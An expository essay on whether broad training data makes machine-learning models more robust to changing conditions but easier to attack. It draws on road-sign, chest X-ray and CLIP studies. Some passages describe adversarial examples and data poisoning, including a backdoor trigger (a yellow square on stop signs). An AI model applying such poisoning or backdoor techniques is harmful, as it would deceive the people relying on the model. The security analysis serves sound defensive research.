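# Specialised or broad training data: robustness to changing conditions and vulnerability to attack

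## What training breadth means, and the claimed trade-off

The training distribution of a machine-learning model is the range of examples it learns from and how often each kind occurs. A developer can keep it narrow, close to the job the model will do, or widen it to include other places, conditions, tasks and sources of data. Narrow training may leave the model unable to cope when the conditions of use change, while broad training may give an attacker more ways to attack it. If both claims hold, the developer faces a trade-off, and the right breadth lies somewhere between the extremes.

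The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, publishes safety guidance for autonomous systems. The January 2022 edition discusses an algorithm that only has to recognise British traffic signs (SCSC, 2022). It suggests that training on continental European and worldwide signs as well as British ones may still be appropriate, because the developer might later sell the algorithm in other markets and because the extra signs "could increase algorithm robustness". SCSC offers no experiment to support the robustness claim, and the passage does not warn that the extra signs might help an attacker.

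The suggestion is to add foreign signs to British ones, not to replace the British ones. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) uses a data set of only German road signs as its example of data that is not relevant to a system for UK roads.

The recogniser's operational domain is the set of conditions and inputs for which its developer intends it, such as British roads in any weather, seen through a particular make of camera. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the inputs that arrive in use. SCSC distinguished shifts in the inputs from shifts in the relationship between an input and its correct output. Snow on the signs changes the inputs. If the government gave an existing symbol a new meaning, the correct output would change even though the photographs looked the same. Training on photographs from snowier countries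 might help with the snow, but old photographs, however varied, would not help with the new meaning. A model has natural robustness if it keeps its performance under shifts that nobody engineered to cause errors.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model err. A few strips of tape on a stop sign might leave it legible to a driver but make an image-recognition model read it as a speed limit sign. The usual measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under an attack of a specified type and strength. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of such attacks, contrasts robust accuracy with standard accuracy, which is measured without an attack.

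Data poisoning happens earlier, before or during training, when an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the model misbehaves. SCSC warned that a small number of crafted samples can create a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker can trigger later. For example, if somebody adds photographs of stop signs with a small yellow square on them and labels them all as speed limit signs, the model might read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any with a yellow square.

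The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers on both threats. Its *Machine learning principles* also cover privacy attacks, in which someone queries a model to copy it or recover its training data. Those attacks threaten confidentiality, whereas the trade-off is usually about errors.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates adversarial from non-adversarial failures. A car that misreads a road sign because of snow may have the same accident as one that misreads it because of tape an attacker put there. Researchers still have reason to distinguish the two, because an attacker can look for the model's weakest point.

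### Four domains of inputs

Ashmore and colleagues gave a more exact way to separate ordinary inputs from hostile ones. They defined four sets:

- The input domain space, I, contains every input that the model can accept.
- The operational domain space, O ⊂ I, contains the inputs that one may expect the model to receive within its intended operational domain.
- The failure domain space, F ⊂ I, contains the inputs that the model may receive if something else in the system fails.
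- The adversarial domain space, A ⊂ I, contains the inputs that the model may receive while an adversary is attacking it.

They illustrate the line between O and F with a camera lens. A fly on the lens belongs in O because it is part of the environment, while a crack in the lens belongs in F because it is a fault in the system.

For a model that accepts greyscale images of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible values for each pixel, the input space I contains 256^65,536 images, a number with nearly 158,000 digits. Almost all of them look like static. No training set covers a noticeable fraction of I, so "broad" can only mean broad relative to something much smaller. The natural candidate is O, which Ashmore and colleagues expected to be a surface of far fewer dimensions inside I. They listed measuring how completely a data set covers O as an unsolved problem, and measuring how completely it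 covers A as another.

The definitions allow O, F and A to overlap. For example, a football fan's sticker on a stop sign belongs in O, and an attacker could put an identical sticker in the same place. The two halves of the trade-off are still about different things, because the worry about narrow training concerns parts of O that the training data misses, while the worry about attackers concerns A. Adding Portuguese or Japanese signs to the British recogniser's training set mostly adds examples from outside O, in the hope of improving performance inside it. We can't tell from the definitions how this would affect performance on A.

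Developers can make a model less vulnerable to attack by adding adversarial inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data, a practice known as adversarial training. Ashmore and colleagues noted that this appears counter-intuitive, because such inputs are very unlikely in ordinary use, but that it can reduce misclassification. The added inputs broaden the training set and may also make attacks less effective.

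Poisoning fits the scheme less well, because all four sets contain inputs to a finished model, whereas a poisoner tampers with the training set. Only the trigger, the stop sign with the yellow square, belongs in A.

### Input, task and source breadth

SCSC's suggestion to add foreign signs could broaden training in three ways, separately or together. If the developer files French and Polish give-way signs under the existing label "give way", the recogniser has the same job but sees more varied examples. This increases input breadth, the range of conditions (places, weather, devices, languages, styles) that the training data covers for a given task. If the developer creates new labels for signs that Britain does not use, this increases task breadth, the number of classes, tasks or abilities the model has to learn. If the foreign photographs come from a website where anyone can upload pictures,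 this increases source breadth, which covers both how many origins the data has and how open those origins are to outsiders.

Dataset size and model capacity often grow along with them. Dataset size is the number of examples. Model capacity is how complicated a pattern the model can express, which depends on its architecture and its number of adjustable parameters.

All five can move separately. Imagine a recogniser for 50 classes of British sign. Its developer has 50,000 daytime photographs from the company's own cars and trains a network with 10 million parameters. (The 50,000 follows a rule of thumb in NCSC's guidance of 1,000 images per class for computer vision.)

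| What changes | How the developer changes it | What stays fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input breadth | Swap half the photographs for ones that the same cars took at night and in rain | 50 classes, company cars, 50,000 photographs, same network |
| Task breadth | Have staff label the same photographs for damage to the sign as well as its meaning | The photographs and their origin; the network needs only a small extra output |
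| Source breadth | Swap half the photographs for public uploads of the same signs in the same conditions | 50 classes, daytime, 50,000 photographs, same network |
| Dataset size | Send the same cars down the same roads at the same hours until there are 500,000 photographs | Conditions, classes, origin, network |
| Model capacity | Train a network with 100 million parameters | All of the data |

In practice the five tend to vary together. NCSC's rule of thumb is another 1,000 images for each new class, so a broader task also needs a larger dataset. Rare conditions are expensive to photograph, which pushes developers to use other people's data. A "narrow" and a "broad" model may therefore differ in several ways, and breadth may not explain the result of comparing them.

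Differences in size make it especially hard to isolate the effect of breadth. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves that, even in a simple model of how data arises, learning to resist adversarial examples can require significantly more examples than learning to classify ordinary inputs. This gap holds for any training algorithm and any family of models. If a broad data set is also larger, a gain in robust accuracy might therefore come entirely from its size.

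Model capacity causes a similar confusion because its effect depends on the data. NCSC advised developers to match a model's capacity to the size and variety of the data set. A model with too much capacity may behave unreliably over a larger share of possible inputs and may give attackers room to hide malware. A model with too little performs poorly on edge cases and is easier to trick, according to NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). Broadening the data without changing the network may therefore correct an excess of capacity or create a shortage.

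### The argument for a trade-off

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Narrow training fails when conditions vary.
2. Broader training gives attackers more openings.
3. The same design choice governs both effects.
4. Therefore the best breadth lies somewhere in between, and the developer must justify it.

Besides premise 1, the argument requires that broader training would have prevented a narrowly trained model's failure in new conditions, which the failure alone does not show. Experiments could therefore refute the argument in two ways. They might show that narrow models hold up under changed conditions as well as broad ones of the same size and capacity, or that narrow models do fail but broader data does not reduce the failures. The premise also does not apply to systems whose operational domain is narrow and stays that way. For a camera that reads labels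 under fixed lighting in a factory, for example, conditions hardly vary, so the developer loses little by training narrowly.

Premise 2 would be in doubt for adversarial examples if robust accuracy stayed level or rose as breadth increased, with dataset size, model capacity and attack strength held fixed. It would be in doubt for poisoning if attackers succeeded no more often against models trained on many open sources than against models trained on a few closed ones.

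The phrase "more openings" is also vague. A recogniser with 50 classes has 49 possible wrong answers for each sign, and one with 200 classes has 199, so an attacker has more errors to choose from. But an attacker usually needs only one error that matters. If making a stop sign pass for a speed limit is equally hard with both recognisers, the additional 150 wrong answers may be useless to him. The number of possible attacks is therefore weak evidence of vulnerability, and a developer can learn much more from the success rate of the best attack and the resources it requires.

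The third premise may be the weakest. It fails if developers can easily remove the risk that comes with breadth while keeping the benefit, in which case there is no trade-off. The developer of the British recogniser could send company cars out at night and in snow, which would widen the range of conditions without accepting data from outsiders. He could also check outside photographs before using them, add adversarial training, or restrict which inputs the finished system accepts. Each of these measures has drawbacks, and none is certain to work.

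The conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are granted. Suppose, as a simplification, that breadth is a single number, b. Let S(b) be the expected harm from changed conditions, which falls as b rises, and let T(b) be the expected harm from attacks, which rises with b. The developer wants to minimise S(b) + T(b). If S(b) = 10 − 3b and T(b) = b, for b between 0 and 3, the total is 10 − 2b, and the broadest training available is best. An intermediate breadth is best only if the first increases in breadth prevent more harm than they cause and the last increases cause more than they prevent. This happens when S(b) = 16/b and T(b) = b, for positive b, where the total is lowest at b = 4.

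In the second pair of curves, the best breadth also depends on how likely an attack is. If T(b) is multiplied by a factor p, the likelihood of an attack relative to the original case, the optimum moves to b = 4/√p. If attacks are a sixteenth as likely, the best breadth rises from 4 to 16. These figures are invented, but the dependence is fairly general. A system under constant attack should not use the same training data as one that nobody has a motive to attack merely because they do the same job. The second half of the conclusion, that the developer must justify the choice, still holds, and if anything matters more when there is no presumption in favour of a middle level of breadth.

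A more serious problem is that there are several kinds of breadth, so the word can change meaning between premises 1 and 2. Someone might support the claim about narrow training with a recogniser that learned from daytime photographs and failed at night, and the claim about attackers with a case of poisoned photographs on a public website. Both observations could be correct, but the first concerns input breadth and the second concerns source breadth, and a developer can increase one without the other. The argument is valid only if the same kind of breadth both makes a model more robust to changing conditions and makes it more vulnerable to attack. That might be true of input breadth, of task breadth, or only of the combination that developers choose because it is cheap, so researchers need to test each kind separately.

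### What existing guidance states

Safety and security bodies have published parts of the argument. In its remark about foreign signs, SCSC cautiously suggests that broader data might help when conditions change, and it separately asks developers in its guidance to protect against distribution shift. NCSC told designers to consider what would happen if a model's error rate rose sharply, and named unfamiliar inputs, drifting data and attacks as possible causes.

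The guidance on attackers is clearest about data sources. NCSC warned that relying on third-party data sets gives an adversary the chance to mislabel examples or insert triggers. In separate advice on language models, it said that these models are typically trained on vast amounts of data from the open internet, and that attackers can tamper with this data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warned that open-source models and data sets from public websites can increase supply-chain risks.

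NCSC's advice comes close to describing a trade-off. The agency recommended that developers who cannot get trusted data consider synthetic data, or techniques for learning from limited data, before turning to untrusted sources. It also acknowledged that the usual methods of stretching a small data set can only rework what is already in it, or may introduce quirks of the simulator that produced the images. A developer who follows this advice may accept less variety in return for more control over where the data came from, so the breadth of sources does involve a real choice between robustness and security.

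NCSC's guidance on input breadth implies nearly the opposite of premise 2. NCSC explained that excess capacity is dangerous partly because training data may not adequately cover the space of inputs, and its 2022 edition added that attackers may exploit regions outside the training distribution. On that view, thin coverage creates vulnerabilities, and more varied data could remove some of them.

Directly after the road-sign passage, SCSC warned about a risk of attack in transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network that has already been trained, often by someone else, and adapts it to a particular task. SCSC described this as a more extreme version of the same general approach and asked developers to address the possibility that the original network contains a backdoor. That risk comes from the network's unknown history, so a developer who collected their own signs from around the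 world and trained a network from scratch would not inherit it. The warning is therefore not a statement of the trade-off, though its placement could make it look like one.

There is less evidence on task breadth. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the NCSC attributes the larger attack surface of machine-learning systems to rapid development cycles, unique architectures, large model sizes and widespread use of open-source components. It does not list the number of abilities a model has, though a model with many abilities will often be large and use open-source components.

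The claimed trade-off is easy to confuse with one between a model's general accuracy and its resistance to deception. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, discusses an antivirus system that identifies 99 percent of malware but is still easy to deceive with camouflaged files. Hardening the system against camouflage might make it less accurate on malware in general. This conflict could arise with narrow or broad training data, so evidence for it does not show that breadth helps attackers.

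None of this guidance connects the steps into the full argument, and the trade-off is not an established theorem. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* proves a theorem about the number of training examples, not their breadth, so a developer could meet its requirement with half a million photographs of the same British signs.

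## Specialised models in changed conditions, and what broader data repairs

Researchers have plenty of evidence that narrowly trained models fail when conditions vary. Whether broader data would have prevented it depends on what caused the failure. Two common causes are shortcut learning and underspecification.

### Shortcut learning

Suppose that all the 20 mph signs in the British recogniser's training photographs stand near schools, with railings behind them. A model that detects railings would identify these signs perfectly, both in training and in a test on further photographs of the same streets, but it would fail on 20 mph signs without railings. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this kind of decision rule a "shortcut", meaning one that performs well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data that differ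 from it systematically.

They illustrated the idea by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by position, not appearance.

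At least three rules fit the training pictures: one based on shape, one on position, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The researchers wanted the network to use shape, but position worked just as well on these pictures. A million more pictures with the same arrangement would not have helped, but far fewer with the shapes in random places might have.

Geirhos and colleagues argued that the same is true of real data, and that even very large and varied collections contain systematic biases. For example, most photographs of cows include grass, so a network trained on them may not recognise a cow on a beach. If the developer downloads ten times as many photographs, most of the new ones will include grass too.

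Changing the model's architecture can also prevent shortcuts. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used position as a shortcut to tell the stars from the moons.

### Underspecification

Sometimes a shortcut is the best rule a model can learn from its training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image did not show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse in testing. But the ink would be missing in use, when the model was supposed to help make the diagnosis. Any model that did well on such data would probably have the same fault.

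In other cases a sound rule would score just as well as the shortcut, but the training procedure cannot distinguish between them. D'Amour and colleagues called a procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution. They compared it to a system with more unknowns than equations, which has many solutions. These models may behave very differently once conditions change, and the developer gets one of them more or less at random.

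To show this, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 classes. The copies differed only in their random starting values. On ordinary test photographs they averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have thought them interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted which copies would do better on the altered ones.

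The researchers repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger image collection. These copies did far better on pixelated photographs, averaging 55.5 percent. But their scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points on photographs with distorted contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones. More data and a larger network had together raised the average, but the copies still differed in how well they handled altered photographs.

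D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Its training images came from the United States and India and were taken with four types of camera. The researchers trained ten copies of the model and tested them on a fifth type of camera, where their scores varied more than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but chance alone would produce so large a difference less than 1 percent of the time. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease on each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the fifth. Training on four types of camera therefore did not determine how the model would behave on another.

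These causes call for different repairs. For the ink, the developer has to change the training data, perhaps by discarding the marked photographs, because otherwise training will favour the wrong rule. If the procedure is underspecified, he could train several copies and keep the one that does best with an unfamiliar camera, without adding anything to the training set. Broader data can also help if it includes cases where the competing rules disagree.

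### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a model can do when conditions change. Their theorem is about a model, h, that sorts inputs into two classes, such as "stop sign" and "not a stop sign". The model learns from a source distribution, S, and the developer uses it on a target distribution, T. Leaving aside the uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample, the bound is:

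ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

The left-hand side, ε_T(h), is the model's error rate in the new conditions. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error rate in the old conditions, which the developer can estimate with an ordinary test.

The second term depends on the divergence, d(S, T), which measures how far apart the source and target distributions are for the family of models the developer is choosing from. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of models. Differences between the distributions that affect none of the models add nothing to the bound.

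The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single model in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no model in the family is good at both distributions.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let h* be the model with the lowest total error.

1. The error of h on T is at most the error of h* on T plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on T.
2. By the definition of the divergence, h and h* disagree on T at most ½d(S, T) more often than they disagree on S.
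3. Whenever h and h* disagree on S, at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as the sum of their error rates on S.

Adding these up gives ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T), plus the errors of h* on S and T, which are λ.

Suppose one stop-sign recogniser uses colour and another uses shape. By day, each is wrong on 1 percent of photographs, and they disagree on 1 percent. At night, under orange street lights, they disagree on 30 percent, and the shape recogniser is wrong on 3 percent. If no other pair of models has a larger change in disagreement rate between day and night, ½d(S, T) is 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. If the shape recogniser also has the lowest combined day and night error of any model, λ is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. The bound on night-time error is then 0.01 + 0.29 + 0.04 = 0.34 for both recognisers.

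The shape recogniser's actual error at night is 3 percent, and the colour recogniser's must be between 27 and 33 percent. The bound can't distinguish them because it uses only their daytime scores, which are equal. Underspecification therefore has a natural place in the theory: the divergence is large when models that agree in training conditions come apart elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues measured something similar. On ImageNet test photographs from 113 classes, two copies of their ResNet-50 disagreed 24.5 percent of the time on average. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles, they disagreed 50.9 percent of the time. (This is only an analogy, since the theorem covers two classes.)

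Suppose the developer replaces half of the daytime photographs with ones taken under street lights. The two recognisers disagree on 15.5 percent of the mixed set, so the gap in their disagreement rate between training and night-time use falls from 29 points to 14.5. The colour recogniser also gets at least 14 percent of the mixed set wrong, compared with 2 percent for the shape recogniser, so training should now favour shape over the colour shortcut.

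It would not help if λ is large. In the earlier example of a symbol with a new meaning, if the symbol appears on 5 percent of signs, no recogniser could read it correctly both in the old photographs and on the road, so λ would be at least 0.05. Developers may also find λ hard to measure. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring it usually requires at least some labelled data from the target conditions. Unlabelled photographs might be enough to show that night looks different from day, but the developer needs labels for a few of them to know whether one model could handle both.

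The theorem is helpful as a list of the things that can go wrong, but it is not much use for calculating the error of a real network. Its full form includes a further term because the divergence has to be estimated from samples. This term depends on the model family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can sort into two classes in every possible way. If the VC dimension were 1,000, the developer would need about 60 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution to reduce the term to 0.1, and large networks generally have much higher VC dimensions.

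### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a model trained on one hospital's chest X-rays would work at another. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They set aside 20 percent of patients from each of NIH and Mount Sinai for testing, so no patient appeared in both the training and the test data, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

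The researchers trained one network on NIH data, one on Mount Sinai data and one on both. All three had the same design and were pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers scored each network by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai pooled |
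| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.773 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.862 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.931 |

The two models trained on data from a single hospital each did significantly worse at the other hospital. The NIH model dropped from 0.750 at NIH to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai model dropped from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but this is weak evidence that they transferred well, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the estimates are very uncertain.

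Narrow training may not explain the whole drop. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unwell to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling standard was also looser than that of the other two data sets, because its software counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This difference in labelling adds to λ in the bound, so more varied images would not remove it.

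A model trained and used at a single hospital can also learn shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell which department of Mount Sinai an X-ray came from, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent), so a pneumonia model could improve its score by recognising the scanner. Such a model might get worse if the hospital replaced its scanners, even if every X-ray still came from that hospital.

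The experiment is from 2018 and used stored images, so its figures do not estimate how well current products perform in a new hospital. But safety engineers still regard the underlying problem as open. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that generalising from design-stage checks to safety in operation is problematic, and recommended monitoring systems throughout their lives.

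Hodge and colleagues also distinguished gaps in a model's knowledge by their origin. A traffic-sign detector for European cars may do badly on a rare European sign because the training set has too few photographs of it. It may also fail to learn a sign because of the developer's training settings, which may have been chosen, for example, to give the best overall score. A Chinese sign lies outside the operational domain, and the developer never claimed that the detector could read it. More data is the obvious repair for the rare sign, but it may not help with a sign missed because of the training settings. The developer can reasonably leave out the Chinese sign as long as the car stays in Europe.

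### What happened when the hospitals pooled their data

The network that Zech and colleagues trained on both hospitals did about as well at each hospital as the model trained on that hospital alone, scoring 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai. It scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, far above what either single-hospital model scored at its own hospital, so the pooled score alone would make the broader data look more helpful than it was.

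The high pooled score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of X-rays were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH, so a model could do well by ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. This rule ignores the lungs, yet it has an AUC of 0.861. Networks can apply it easily, since one trained to identify the hospital was right about 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

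Zech and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it caught 95 percent of pneumonia cases. The jointly trained model then correctly cleared 71 percent of X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled test set, but only 23 percent in Indiana. A screening programme using it there would have sent the other 77 percent for an unnecessary second look.

The researchers then isolated the cause by varying only how pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. Each of the five training cohorts had 20,000 patients, 10,000 from each hospital, and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent.

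| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on pooled test | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the model did on patients from the same two hospitals. None of the improvement carried over to Indiana. All four unbalanced models scored lower there than the balanced one, but the figures are too uncertain to prove that imbalance made them worse.

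A second source can therefore create a shortcut that neither source contains on its own. A model trained only on NIH images could gain nothing by recognising them as NIH images, since all its images came from there. The same could happen with road signs. If the recogniser's only snowy photographs come from Poland, and Polish contributors mostly photographed warning signs, the recogniser will learn to treat snow as evidence for a warning sign. It might then find a British speed limit sign in snow harder to recognise than before the developer added the Polish data.

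The balanced cohort suggests that making each class about equally common in every source could help. That can mean discarding a lot of data. The developer also needs to know which differences between sources matter, and Zech and colleagues learned about the two departments' scanners only after looking through the images.

Pooling the data may still have helped. The jointly trained model scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the single-hospital models. The Indiana data had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the difference could be due to chance. The joint model also had more training images than either of the others, so even a real improvement might not have come from variety.

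### Why CLIP is robust to natural shifts

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI researchers described in 2021, is better evidence that broader data can help. It learned from 400 million images and accompanying text, and it classifies a photograph by finding the best match among phrases such as "a photo of a cow". It was much more robust than earlier models to several kinds of distribution shift. CLIP is now old, but researchers have learned a lot from it by training their own versions on different data.

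Comparing models in new conditions is difficult because a more accurate model usually does better everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy in the new conditions minus the accuracy one would predict from its score in the original ones. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, gave the formula:

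ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the original test set, usually ImageNet's, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test set. Researchers fit the curve β to the scores of many ordinary ImageNet models, so β(acc₁(f)) is the expected accuracy on the shifted set for an ordinary model that matches f's accuracy on the original set.

For example, most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of test photographs. CLIP models lose about 6. If a CLIP model scored 75 percent on ImageNet, it would get about 69 percent on ImageNetV2, while an ordinary model with the same ImageNet score would get about 63 percent. The CLIP model's effective robustness is the difference, about 6 points.

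Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the size of the training set, the mixture of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts in classification, and the training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image to its own text. They ruled out size because earlier experiments had shown that removing training images at random made models less accurate but did not change their effective robustness. A random sample of a collection is smaller but covers much the same range, so this result separates the effect of breadth from that of dataset size.

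To test whether training on text makes a model more robust, the team found the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one model on the images and this text, using CLIP's method, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The two models were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

They then tried the reverse, removing most of the text from YFCC-15M, a collection of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP does become more robust. They trained a network on the images alone and then taught it ImageNet's classes with 1.7 million images whose captions contained a class name. This network was 35.7 percent accurate on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 percent on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained with all the captions scored 37.9 and 19.9 percent, and the two had similar effective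 robustness.

The remaining possible causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Over a hundred experiments with different prompts produced no real gain, and training objectives similar to CLIP's had little or no effect when the images came from ImageNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes almost entirely from CLIP's training distribution, which they described as more diverse.

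The experiments support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The team showed that robustness depends on the images and not on the other factors they changed, but they did not vary diversity by itself. YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in many ways, any of which might be responsible. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

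Effective robustness can also mislead a developer who needs correct answers. The CLIP model that learned from YFCC-15M was robust for its level of accuracy, but it was wrong about four out of five images in the shifted tests. Fang and colleagues noted that mixing a model's answers with random guesses can raise its effective robustness, because random guesses are no less accurate on shifted data. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) proposed a standard closer to what a safety engineer needs, which is that performance must not fall below a stated tolerance over a stated range of changes. They also described relative robustness, the gain in accuracy on shifted data from one version of a model to another. An improvement should raise both effective and relative robustness.

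### Variety or resemblance to the test

CLIP might have done well simply because the test images resembled its training data. Researchers usually test robustness with drawings, artworks and unusual photographs, which are unfamiliar to a model trained only on ImageNet. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which may have included many similar pictures. If so, the tests hardly changed the conditions for CLIP.

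Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* using LAION-400M, a public collection of web images that other researchers had used to reproduce CLIP. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1 percent of the black-and-white drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, while ImageNet's own training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04 percent. Similarity also predicted accuracy well. CLIP correctly classified 35 percent of the drawings that had no close counterpart in its training data, and up to 69 percent of those with a duplicate.

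A correlation like this could arise because some drawings are more typical than others, and therefore both easier to recognise and more common on the web. So the researchers removed images from the training data and trained CLIP again. They started with a version of LAION from which duplicates and very similar images had been removed, leaving about 200 million. When they discarded the images most similar to the test set, accuracy fell much faster than when they discarded the same number at random. When they discarded the least similar images first, accuracy held steady until only 100 million were left.

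Their main experiment was more precise. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the test image more closely. The remaining collection was still vast, but it was no closer to the test images than ImageNet was. If resemblance explained CLIP's success, a model trained on this collection should have lost its advantage. Its accuracy dropped on some test sets but stayed high overall. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance is not enough to explain CLIP's performance and that other properties of the data must matter.

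This makes it more plausible, though not conclusively so, that variety has a benefit of its own. The researchers deleted pictures that were too similar to a particular test drawing, but they did not delete all drawings. A sketch of a teapot may differ enough from every test image to remain in the data, and many such sketches could teach a model how drawings in general relate to photographs. CLIP may cope with unfamiliar drawings because it has seen many others, and it might do much worse with a style of image that its training data lacked entirely.

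The same study also gives a reason not to collect everything. A CLIP model trained on 100 million LAION images, chosen for their similarity to six common test sets, roughly matched one trained on twice as many. It also did better than a model trained on 100 million images that the researchers had only deduplicated. The least relevant half of the larger collection had added nothing measurable on these tests. A developer can't select data for conditions he hasn't foreseen, but he often knows something about the conditions his model will meet. For the British recogniser, photographs of signs in fog would probably help more than the same number of photographs of cows.

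### Adding more sources

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on each of six sources of captioned images (Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two collections from the wider web) and tested them on ImageNet and four shifted versions of it. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on drawings, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

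The team trained CLIP on 7.5 million Flickr images and 7.5 million from LAION, and compared it with models trained on 15 million images from one source or the other. The mixed model did not combine the strengths of its sources, and its robustness fell between that of the two single-source models. As the team varied the proportions, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Combining the outputs of two separately trained models also gave intermediate robustness. The team proved, for a simple mathematical model, that mixing in a less robust source dilutes the benefit of a better one.

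Because the total was held at 15 million, each new image displaced an old one. This is a fair test of breadth, but it is not what most developers do. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also trained a model on all 30 million images from the two sources, and its effective robustness again fell in between. A larger training set generally makes a model more accurate, and its accuracy in new conditions tends to rise as well, but the added data did not make this model more robust than one would expect for its accuracy.

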